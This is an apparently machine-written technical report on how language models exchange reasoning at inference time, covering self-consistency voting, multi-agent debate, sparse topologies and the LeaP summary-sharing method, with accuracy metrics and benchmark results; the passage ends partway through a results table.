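# Peer Exchange Among Language Models at Inference Time: When Shared Reasoning Improves or Damages Answers

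## How language models exchange reasoning and how the effect is measured

In peer exchange methods, several language models, or several runs of one model, work on the same question and read some of each other's work before answering. The exchange happens at inference time, when trained models are answering questions, and does not change the models themselves. Researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, where they can check the answers.

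Here, a peer is another model, or another run of the same model, working on the same question. A peer message is what the peer shares, and the receiver is the model that reads it. A correct message can help the receiver fix a mistake, but a wrong one can lead it to abandon a correct answer. Exchange also uses computing time that the same models could have spent answering separately and voting.

### Reasoning traces and sampling

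A language model writes in small units called tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next. For hard questions, developers prompt or train the model to write out its working, called a reasoning trace or path, before its answer. Because each token becomes part of the input for later ones, a bad choice of method early in the trace can cause errors throughout the rest of it.

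If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the model gives much the same trace every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. A token with raw score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature, so a low T concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens and a high T spreads it more widely. One different token early on may lead to a different solution, so that one trace uses coordinates and another uses similar triangles. Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o at that setting on 4,900 questions, and the copies disagreed on 1,048 of them.

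This variation makes several traces useful together. *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) likens a single trace to a depth-first search, which follows one route and can get stuck on it, and a set of traces to a breadth-first search. In tests by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), reported in *HeavySkill*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Thinking averaged 81.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions over 16 traces per question, yet at least one of the 16 was right on 94.9% of the questions. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice. Still, the set often contains the correct answer, and the difficulty is picking it out.

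### Self-consistency

The oldest widely used way to choose among a model's sampled answers involves no exchange. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The experimenter gives the model the question and a prompt that elicits written reasoning (for arithmetic, eight worked examples). The model then samples many traces independently. Finally, a program extracts the answer at the end of each trace, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. Self-consistency is therefore a form of majority voting in which the winner needs only more votes than any other answer.

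In one of their test questions, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The right answer is 25 miles, but greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40, which leaves out the last 15 miles. Suppose five sampled traces end in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25. The vote returns 25. It would also return 25 if the traces ended in 25, 40, 45, 25 and 20, because two traces agree on the right answer and the three wrong answers all differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) generalizes this, noting that a model that is right 30% of the time can still produce the correct answer by vote if its wrong answers are diverse.

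The vote fails, however, when the answers are 40, 40, 40, 25 and 25, because the majority answer is wrong. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports a real case on a competition problem about counting permutations. Four of 16 samples reached the correct answer, 396, and the other twelve all answered 1. Such correlated errors, where samples go wrong together, limit how much voting can help.

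The original gains were large, but they come from models that are now old. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% with one greedy trace to 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled traces. A version of GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%, while the much smaller UL2-20B only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM gave its trace brought no improvement (74.1%), so the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which traces were sound. The size of the majority was a better guide, since answers were right more often when more samples agreed.

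Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. A single trace scored 98%, and 15 traces scored 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens. The study is small, and Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes as the original method does. Still, a model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most two points. Voting still helps when there is more room to improve. In the *HeavySkill* tests, a vote over 16 traces raised Claude 4.5 Thinking's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 83.1% to 90.0%.

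### The choices that define an exchange scheme

Exchange begins when one model's message is added to another model's input. Designers must first decide whether that message will be a bare answer, an answer with full reasoning, a critique of another model's work, or a short summary. Longer messages give the receiver more to check but take more tokens to write and read. In the GPT-4o tests by Hao and colleagues, the total was 4,522 tokens per question with a round of bare answers and 7,019 with a round of full reasoning.

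The content of models' messages also depends on their instructions. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, labelled the contents of 41,330 recorded exchanges among trios of Qwen2.5 models. On mathematics, at least 88% of the messages contained reasoning under every design. Verification was much less common. With one of the two Qwen models, it appeared in 44% of messages when the design assigned opposing stances and a judge, but in only about 9% when all three models read each other's answers and revised their own.

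The schemes differ more in when models share reasoning than in what they share. In debate, the models finish their answers, read one another's, and revise over one or more rounds. In synthesis from attempts, a model reads several finished attempts, or summaries of them, and writes a new answer. In other schemes, reasoning paths exchange messages before they finish. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which every path stops at regular intervals, writes a summary of at most 256 tokens, and receives summaries from others. According to the survey on parallel reasoning, a method called Group Think goes further and makes every path's text visible to the others token by token.

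Designers of an exchange also have to decide which models read which. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes these arrangements as directed graphs, in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second reads the first. If N reasoning paths all read each other, a single round involves N(N − 1) readings, which is 20 for five paths and 992 for 32. To reduce this number, *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* gives each path only two or four summaries, chosen by how similar they are to its own. The peers may be copies of one model or different models. The number of rounds also varies, with Hao and colleagues using one and Chun and Ahmed using three.

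The last choice is how the group reaches a single answer. Tillmann finds that most systems use a majority vote, a judge or a consensus rule. For Tillmann, consensus means that no model disagrees with the proposed answer, whereas Chun and Ahmed end the exchange once half of the models agree. Chun and Ahmed also use "debate" only for the design with opposing stances and a judge, and call the read-and-revise design "collective refinement". In this report, "debate" means read-and-revise, with or without assigned stances.

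### Average accuracy and voted accuracy

Two scores recur in this literature, and they can move apart. Average accuracy, or Pass@1, is the share of individual answers that are correct: with N answers to a question, count the correct ones, divide by N, and average over the questions. Voted accuracy, or Cons@N, is the share of questions on which the most common of the N answers is correct. (Pass@N, easily confused with Pass@1, is the share of questions on which at least one answer is correct.)

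Take two questions with five answers each, and assume that all the wrong answers to a question agree. The numbers are invented.

| | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, correct answers | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Question 2, correct answers | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Voted accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy has risen by 30 points, but majority-vote accuracy has not changed, because question 1 had a correct majority from the start and question 2 still lacks one. If one more answer to question 2 changed from wrong to right, average accuracy would rise by another 10 points and majority-vote accuracy by 50.

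Published results show the same pattern. When a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used the summary scheme of *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* on the 2025 competition problems, its average accuracy rose from 48.64% to 54.17%, but its voted accuracy over 32 paths stayed at 60.00%. Exchange already requires several paths, and voting over them takes very little extra computation, so a gain in average accuracy alone may not be useful.

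Voting can also score below the average accuracy of the individual answers. If 40% of the answers to a question are right and the other 60% share one error, the question adds 0.4 to the average and nothing to the voting score. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that on the science questions, Claude 4.5 Thinking averaged 81.5% over 16 traces but scored 78.8% by vote. Part of the reason may be that each question has only three wrong options, which makes wrong answers more likely to agree.

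### Harmful revisions, beneficial revisions and the no-peer control

Both accuracy scores are totals, so they can hide many changes to individual answers. A harmful revision changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision does the reverse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tracks these as a "vulnerability rate" and a "recovery rate". Models also swap one wrong answer for another, which counts as a change but doesn't affect accuracy. The change in average accuracy is the number of beneficial revisions minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of answers.

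Rates need more careful interpretation than counts because the damage rate is a share of the initially correct answers, while the repair rate is a share of the initially wrong ones. If a model starts at 90% accuracy and exchange spoils 5% of its correct answers and repairs 40% of its wrong ones, it loses 4.5 points and gains 4. Accuracy falls by half a point even though the repair rate is eight times the damage rate. When a model is already strong, even a low damage rate can outweigh a much higher repair rate.

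When a model changes its answer after reading a peer's response, the change may not have been caused by the peer, because models often change their answers when simply asked to think again. A no-peer control addresses this by having the model reconsider its answer without seeing anyone else's. Hao and colleagues call this control self-reflection, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) calls it reflection, and *The Cost of Consensus* uses isolated self-correction.

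The control, in which models answer again without seeing their peers' responses, greatly changes how much of the gain is credited to the exchange. Hao and colleagues followed 5,200 individual answers on questions where copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. When the copies answered again without seeing their peers' responses, they changed 1,923 answers (37%). Of those changes, 727 were beneficial and 452 harmful, and the difference of 275 accounts for the rise in average accuracy from 36.88% to 42.17%. When the copies read their peers' full reasoning, accuracy rose to 45.87%. A study without the control would have credited the peers with the full gain of nine points, although more than five of those points came from asking again. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote scored 77.35% in both conditions.

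How well a no-peer control isolates peer influence depends on its wording. In a side test on the science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. If the control uses the neutral wording and the debate prompt asks models to reconsider, some of the changes caused by the wording will look like peer influence.

### The benchmarks and where current models stand

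Many of the numbers in this field come from four tests. *EMO* (2026), a paper on a different inference method, gives the dimensions of three of them.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. *EMO* leaves it out of an analysis because it is saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the test to tell them apart.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems per edition, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Three open-weight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score between 97.1% and 99.2% on the 2026 edition.
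- MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, with up to ten options each. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which newer Google models have since overtaken, reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.
- GPQA Diamond, the source of the science questions above, has 198 four-option questions in physics, chemistry and biology by experts in those fields. Eight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* score between 87% and 93.5%, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its index in September as saturated.

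One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a difference of that size in voted accuracy on a single edition may reflect just one question. Many exchange studies also used models that started far below current ones, such as the distilled model at 48.64%. Frontier models are now tested on harder mathematics, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. A model that already scores 97% on AIME cannot gain six points there, and the same scheme may or may not help it on problems it still gets wrong.

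### What each kind of study can answer

Designers can test their own scheme on benchmarks by comparing language models' scores with and without it. A higher score with the scheme could come from the peers' reasoning or from the extra computing. To help separate the two, designers can give the models without exchange as many tokens or samples as the models with it. Researchers also use mathematical models, which start from assumptions about how language models err and revise, to derive the conditions under which exchange should beat a vote. The usefulness of these results depends on how well real language models fit the assumptions.

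Experimenters test how a message affects the model that receives it by planting one they know to be right or wrong and observing the model's answer. This gives the clearest evidence of cause, but in a situation the experimenter has arranged. Records of unscripted exchanges can show how often models send each other good and bad messages, and how the receivers respond. Developers' reports on deployed systems cover the strongest models and the largest budgets, and can show which methods of exchange companies have considered worth paying for.

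## Benchmark tests by designers: debate over complete answers

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of debate that later designers have modified and used as a baseline. The method uses only prompts and needs no training or access to a model's internals.

### The protocol

In round 1, several copies of one model receive the same question. For a word problem, each copy is instructed to solve it, explain its reasoning and finish with a single number. No copy receives another's work, so this round is the same as sampling for self-consistency.

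In round 2, a program pastes the other copies' full answers, including their reasoning, into each copy's conversation, which still contains its own first answer. It then prompts the copy to use these solutions "as additional information" and answer the original problem again, without indicating which solution is right. All the copies revise at the same time, so each one sees the others' answers from the previous round. Later rounds repeat this step with the revised answers. The copies usually end up agreeing, and a majority vote can decide the answer when they don't.

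### One question, followed through a debate

One debate that Du and colleagues printed is over a math problem about hotel laundry. Each room has two sheets, one comforter, twice as many pillowcases as sheets, and twice as many towels as pillowcases. How many pieces of laundry do 80 rooms produce?

Copy A listed 2 sheets, 1 comforter, 4 pillowcases and 8 towels, which makes 15 pieces per room and 1,200 in all. Copy B listed only 2 pillowcases, although it had written "twice as many as sheets" beside the number. That mistake also halved its towel count to 4, so B got 9 pieces per room and 720 in all.

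In round 2, B read A's solution, listed 4 pillowcases and 8 towels, and answered 1,200. A kept its answer but incorrectly wrote that B had the right number of pieces per room and had only multiplied by 9 instead of 15. This error did no harm because B was reading A's round 1 solution, which did not include the remark. The list in that solution differed from B's own at the pillowcases. A bare answer would have shown B only that 1,200 and 720 disagree, and a vote between the two copies would have been a tie.

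The same procedure can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another printed debate, the task was to find the true size of an audience that someone had reported as 48, an overstatement of 20%. One copy solved 1.2x = 48 and correctly got 40. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In round 2, the first copy wrote that its peer's method was incorrect, then used that method anyway and answered 38.4. Both copies then rounded to a whole number of people and finished at 38.

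Debate can also produce an answer that no model started with, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard a question about a 200 GB download at 2 GB per minute. At 40%, the computer restarts for 20 minutes and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT gave the correct total of 160: 40 minutes before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file. Bard's working included the step ChatGPT had missed, that the whole file takes 100 minutes. ChatGPT might still have found the error by trying again on its own.

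### The original results

Du and colleagues ran most tests with three copies of a March 2023 GPT-3.5 model and two rounds. Judging by the numbering in their examples, the copies answered independently in the first round and exchanged answers in the second, producing six written answers per question. They compared debate with a single answer, a single answer that the model critiqued and revised, and a vote over three answers.

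| Task | One answer | Answer and self-critique | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choosing chess moves (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU exam questions (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

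The arithmetic and GSM8K tests had 100 problems each. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four problems, and the error margins (3.5 and 3.9 points) are too wide to rule out chance. The 12.8-point lead on arithmetic is much less likely to be due to chance, but a prompt that asked for working in round 1 might have produced some of it without any peers. The prompt asked only for the result of an expression such as 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. In the printed example, one copy answered −244 without showing any steps. After reading a peer's worked steps, it wrote out the steps too and reached the correct answer, −122.

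Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tests, saying the responses were hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU is multiple choice, so a vote over the answer letters would have been easy to add.

On arithmetic, accuracy rose with the number of copies when the debate ran for two rounds. With three copies, it rose with the number of rounds up to four and then levelled off. In a printed debate about a chest of gems, an extra round helped one copy correct its answer. The copy moved from 225 to 560 after first seeing a peer's correct solution, and reached the right total, 595, only after another round.

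With five or more copies of the model, the pasted answers no longer fitted into its input, so Du and colleagues had ChatGPT condense the peers' answers into a single summary. They found that the summaries gave higher accuracy than the full answers. Some of the benefit they found from larger groups may therefore have come from the summaries.

Debate prompts that encouraged the copies to keep their own solutions led to slower agreement and better final answers. Du and colleagues found the models "agreeable" by default and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. They also warned that copies that had converged on a wrong answer would confidently affirm it.

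### Variants from 2023 and 2024

The next designs each changed one part of the protocol. They are dated, since they ran on GPT-3.5 and other models of that time, but current schemes still use their ideas.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exchange-of-Thought*, changed who reads whom. They tried four patterns:

- Every model reads every other model.
- A central model reads all the others, and they read only the centre.
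- The models form a ring, and each reads the one before it.
- The models form a tree, in which siblings read each other and a parent reads both.

A round among n models takes n², 3n − 2, 2n and 7(n − 1)/2 messages respectively, counting each model's rereading of its own last answer. For three models, that is 9, 7, 6 and 7 messages. For 31 models, the full exchange takes 961 messages and the ring takes 62.

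Yin and colleagues also gave the receiver a measure of each peer's confidence, defined as the share of rounds so far in which the peer gave its most common answer. A model that answers 70, 145 and 90 in three rounds scores 1/3, and one that answers 70 every time scores 1. The measure is easy to compute, but it depends only on consistency, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake also scores 1. Adding it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.92 points on average.

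The four patterns scored between 88.4% and 89.0% on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5, so the choice of pattern made little difference in a group that small. A single trace scored 79.1% and a vote over ten traces scored 87.6%. When Yin and colleagues put more complex worked examples in the prompt, a vote over ten traces reached 89.2%, slightly above all four patterns but at about seven times their cost.

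Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, brought different models together: ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. For up to three rounds, each then read the whole group's answers and confidences, with the explanations grouped by answer, and revised its own. The prompt also included human explanations that had previously led the other models to correct a mistake, as examples of what might convince them. The group's answer â came from a weighted vote:

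â = the answer a with the largest Σᵢ f(pᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is model i's answer, pᵢ is its stated confidence, and f rescales that confidence. The last term is 1 if model i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. Suppose two models answer 40 with rescaled confidences of 0.3 each, and the third answers 25 with 0.8. The group's answer is then 25, although a plain majority vote would choose 40.

The mix of models mattered more than the confidence weights. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning, the mixed group of three models scored 79.0%. Its score fell to 77.7% without confidence scores, whereas three copies of ChatGPT under the same scheme scored 72.2%. Discussion also raised the mixed group's weighted-vote score from 74.3% before any exchange to 79.0% after two rounds.

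Chen and colleagues also reran the original debate with copies of a single model and got much less favourable results than Du and colleagues. Three copies of ChatGPT scored 83.0% on GSM8K, about the same as a vote (82.7%), but on StrategyQA they scored 66.7%, against 73.3% for the vote. Three copies of Claude 2 scored 70.7% on GSM8K, compared with 79.3% for Claude 2 alone. Each test had only 100 questions, but the results suggest that the benefit of debate depended heavily on the model and the task.

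Sparse debate keeps the debate protocol but removes some of the links between models. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six copies of GPT-3.5. In the full version each copy read all five peers, and in the sparsest version it read only its two neighbours in a ring. On GSM8K both versions scored 84.5%, and the ring used 43.6% fewer input tokens. On a set of algebra problems the ring scored 66.0% and the full version 64.0%, and the ring again used about 40% fewer tokens. Accuracy rose and fell without a pattern at intermediate numbers of links, so the reduction in tokens is better established than any gain in accuracy.

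To explain why fewer links did no harm, Li and colleagues took three GSM8K questions and varied how many peer solutions a model read and what share of them was correct. Reading more solutions helped when most were correct, as on easy questions, but sharply reduced the chance of a correct answer when most were wrong, as on hard questions. Sparse groups also took longer to agree, so copies had more rounds in which they could change their answers.

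Researchers are still working out how to choose which models to link in a debate. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a method that picks links during the debate, using the models' confidence, disagreements and past reliability. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether such methods are clearly better than assigning each model a few peers at random.

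### Training critics for debate

In the original protocol, the copies are not specially trained to read their peers' answers. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) added such training in *MADA-RL*. They made three generators and three critics from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training a small set of added weights for each. The generators answer in round 1, and each critic then reads all three answers and writes a new one.

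Pulici and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a numerical signal strengthens or weakens the behaviour that produced them. For a critic, the signal is

A = 2(c − g) + l

where c is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, g is the share of generators that were correct, and l is a length term between −0.5 and 0.5 that favours short correct answers. Leaving length aside, a critic earns 2 for a correct answer when every generator was wrong, and nothing for a correct answer when every generator was right. If it gives a wrong answer when all the generators were right, it gets −2. Repeating a correct consensus therefore earns almost nothing, and the largest rewards go to beneficial revisions.

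Across five mathematics tests, the original model averaged 36.1% alone. Six untrained copies in the same two-round debate averaged 39.9%, and the trained generators and critics averaged 41.9%. Debate therefore added 3.8 points, and training added another 2.0. The special training signal may have contributed little to this gain, since critics trained with a standard signal reached 41.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.095). The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus at a rate of 19.6%, only slightly above the 18.5% for untrained copies.

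A third round raised the average to 43.3%. Even with two rounds, the scheme generated 33,818 tokens per question. DeepScaleR, another version of the base model that its developers had trained in full on much more data, scored 44.3% in the same debate. All these percentages are average accuracies of individual answers. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their scheme with voting on the same inference budget, so a vote over the generators' answers might have produced part of the gain.

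### Starting a debate only when a model is unsure

Most debate schemes spend the same effort on every question, even those a model answers correctly right away. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts an exchange only when the model seems unsure. The design draws partly on a mathematical result that debate among similar models does not change expected accuracy.

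One copy, the leader, first answers alone. A program then records the lowest probability the leader gave to any token in its final answer, and the highest entropy at any of those tokens. Entropy measures how widely the leader spread its probability over the possible next tokens. If the probability is too low or the entropy too high, the exchange begins. Otherwise the leader's answer stands.

A prompt instructs a second copy to attack the leader's solution, and the leader revises it. If the leader still seems unsure, another copy offers hints, and if that isn't enough, a copy acting as an expert gives advice. The prompts forbid these helpers to state a final answer, so the leader reads criticism of its work but has no rival answer to adopt, which is a considerable change from the original protocol.

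The scheme depends on the leader's token probabilities to predict whether its answers are right, which they do to some extent. In 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when its lowest token probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. About one in seven of the most confident answers were still wrong, and the scheme never sends these to the helpers.

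The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the approximate number of tokens per question in brackets. Ordinary debate here means three copies of a model debating for two rounds.

| Model | One answer | Vote over seven | Ordinary debate | Confidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
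| Llama-3-8B | 25.7% (600) | 31.8% (4,000) | 24.1% (8,800) | 32.9% (2,800) |

With Gemini, the scheme matched a vote over seven answers using about a fifth of the tokens. Its lead in accuracy was only 0.8 points, or four problems, and shrank to 0.5 points when Yoa and colleagues averaged three runs with the helpers in random order. Answers from Llama, the weakest model, were uncertain more often, so the scheme used the helpers more often and saved fewer tokens. Ordinary debate used the most tokens with every model and scored below a single answer with Gemini and Llama.

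The GPT-4.1-mini figures should be read with some caution. Working alone, the model scored 79.8% on a set of only the hardest MATH problems but 73.0% on the mixed set, so answer formats or marking may have affected the scores. All three models are also well behind current ones. Loo's test suggests that debate now has almost nothing to correct on MATH-500.

Yoa and colleagues also describe exchanges that begin at the right time but still fail. A helper finds the flaw and the leader acknowledges it, but the leader cannot do the algebra needed to repair the solution.

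### The weakness of comparing a debate with one answer

When designers compare debate with a single answer, they can learn whether the whole scheme raises a model's score, but not why. Three copies debating over two rounds write six answers, so the advantage combines the effects of reading peers' answers, sampling several times and answering again. On GSM8K, the apparent gain shrinks considerably when debate is compared with a vote among several answers.

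| Scheme | Gain over one answer (points) | Gain over a vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, Du and colleagues | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Exchange-of-Thought, Yin and colleagues | 9.3–9.9 | 0.9–1.4 |
| ReConcile, Chen and colleagues | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| Sparse debate, Li and colleagues | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The votes range from three answers for Du and colleagues to ten for Yin and colleagues, so the rows cannot be used to rank the schemes. Tillmann notes that the field lacks direct comparisons between designs. The measured gain also depends on which single model is the baseline. ReConcile's 11.6-point gain is over ChatGPT, which also produced the answers for the vote. Claude 2, another member of the group, scored 84.7% on its own with eight worked examples in its prompt, and ReConcile beat that by 0.6 points.

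Comparing debate with a vote alone does not account for the effect of answering again. Chen and colleagues included this effect in one comparison, in which ChatGPT repeatedly revised its own answers without seeing any peer's, and a vote then decided the final answer. Debate among copies of ChatGPT scored higher than this method on GSM8K (83.0% against 81.3%) but lower on StrategyQA (66.7% against 72.2%).

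## Benchmark tests by designers: summaries shared while reasoning is under way

A debate starts only after every model has finished an answer, and by then an early mistake may have shaped the whole reasoning trace. Learning from Peers (LeaP) instead lets reasoning paths exchange summaries as they work. Its designers built it after measuring how much a poor start hurts a model's performance.

### The cost of a bad beginning

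In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, Luo, Du and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 32 traces for every problem in AIME 2024. For each model, the researchers then picked ten problems it had solved only some of the time, kept the first 15% of one failed trace per problem, and had the model continue each trace 16 times. Its accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when it started the same problems from scratch.

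Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning models are poor at correcting themselves, but some drop in accuracy was bound to appear because failed traces have worse beginnings than average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and half of its beginnings lead to the right answer 82% of the time while the other half do so 18% of the time. Most failed traces then have a weak beginning, and continuing from the beginnings of failed traces succeeds about 30% of the time, a drop of 20 points. The experiment therefore shows that the first 15% of a trace can strongly affect whether it succeeds, but not that the model overlooked an error. A weak beginning may contain no error and still commit the trace to a method that is hard to finish.

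*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) looks for the point at which a reasoning trace goes wrong. It cuts failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 at ten evenly spaced places and has the model continue 16 times from each. In the traces it plots, continuations from early cuts often succeed, but the success rate then falls sharply and stays low, so help from peers would have to arrive before that fall. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead trains models to recover without peers by having them practise from the beginnings of failed traces.

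### How LeaP works

LeaP runs many paths on the same question and repeats four steps:

1. After every T tokens, each path pauses. A program adds a sentence such as "Wait, let me quickly recap what I've concluded so far", and the model completes a summary of at most 256 tokens.
2. The program compares each path's summary with all the others and selects k of them for that path, usually two or four.
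3. It pastes the selected summaries into the path's trace, after a sentence in which the model appears to notice its peers' comments and decides to check whether their conclusions differ.
4. The path continues until the next pause or until it gives an answer.

The program measures the similarity of two summaries sᵢ and sⱼ by their wording:

similarity(sᵢ, sⱼ) = 1 − D(sᵢ, sⱼ) / max(|sᵢ|, |sⱼ|)

Here |s| is the length of a summary in characters, and D is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Identical texts score 1. "The answer is 480" and "The answer is 80" differ by one character out of 17 and score 0.94, although at most one can be right. Summaries that disagree can therefore be counted as agreeing, and the same argument in different words can be counted as a new idea.

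Luo and colleagues tried three rules for routing the summaries. Clustered routing sends each path the k summaries most like its own, on the theory that paths with similar reasoning are converging on a solution. Dispersed routing sends the k least similar, which are more likely to contain something new. Hybrid routing sends an equal mix of the most and least similar summaries.

One published example concerns a rhombus ABCD with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is below BD² for every such rhombus. When the model continued alone from a bad beginning, it answered 80. With LeaP, it derived (80 + 96b²)/(1 − b²) for BD² and wrote in its summary that the minimum lies at the limit where b approaches 5/6, but gave no number. One of four peers reported 480, and the model checked this against its own work and correctly gave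 it as the answer. Luo and colleagues label the model's own summary as incorrect, but putting b = 5/6 into its formula gives 480, so the model was one step from the answer before it saw the peer's.

In two other examples, the exchange failed. A 7-billion-parameter model used up its 256 tokens before reaching its result, so its peers would have received an incomplete argument. QwQ-32B read four peer summaries but ignored them, writing "But since I'm alone, I'll proceed".

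### Gains in average accuracy

The main tests used 32 paths per mathematics problem and eight per GPQA Diamond question. The mathematics problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of ten reference problems from the 2025 AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). The table gives average accuracy in percent without exchange and with LeaP set to four summaries and dispersed routing.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIMO 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Mean |
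|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 51.35 → 60.52 | 37.81 → 38.44 | 37.50 → 45.00 | 46.91 → 55.56 | 43.39 → 49.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 64.47 → 77.29 | 48.64 → 54.17 | 46.87 → 51.25 | 53.47 → 55.05 | 53.36 → 59.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.69 → 85.83 | 68.13 → 71.67 | 63.75 → 67.19 | 58.00 → 63.32 | 67.39 → 72.00 |

All twelve scores rose, by 0.6 to 12.8 points. With LeaP, QwQ-32B also beat the full DeepSeek-R1, a model about 20 times its size, by an average of 3.3 points on the three mathematics tests. Without LeaP, it had already nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 (79.69% against 79.8%), and with LeaP it was still eight points behind on GPQA Diamond.

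The routing rule made little difference. With four summaries, QwQ-32B averaged 70.96% across the tests with clustered routing, 71.02% with hybrid and 72.00% with dispersed. Choosing peers at random gave 71.75%. For the 14B model, random choice (59.63%) was slightly better than dispersed routing (59.44%). As in the sparse debates among copies of GPT-3.5, who reads whom seems to matter less than having some exchange.

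LeaP's responses were about as long as those from independent paths. With LeaP, QwQ-32B used 16.4% fewer phrases that signal second thoughts. Luo and colleagues conclude that peers' results reduce the need for reflection, although fewer second thoughts could also mean that the model checked its work less.

### Average accuracy rose more than the vote

Voting over the paths takes almost no extra compute, so voted accuracy is the fairer test of what the summaries add. The table gives means over the three mathematics tests, with average accuracy first and voted accuracy second. It includes LeaP-T, a set of models that Luo and colleagues trained to write and use summaries.

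| Model | No exchange | Training without LeaP | LeaP | LeaP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.56 / 36.67 | 23.19 / 41.11 | 25.66 / 35.56 | 28.02 / 45.56 |
| 7B | 42.22 / 57.78 | 40.35 / 57.78 | 47.99 / 60.00 | 49.90 / 65.56 |
| 14B | 53.33 / 66.67 | 52.71 / 68.89 | 60.90 / 67.78 | 61.08 / 71.11 |

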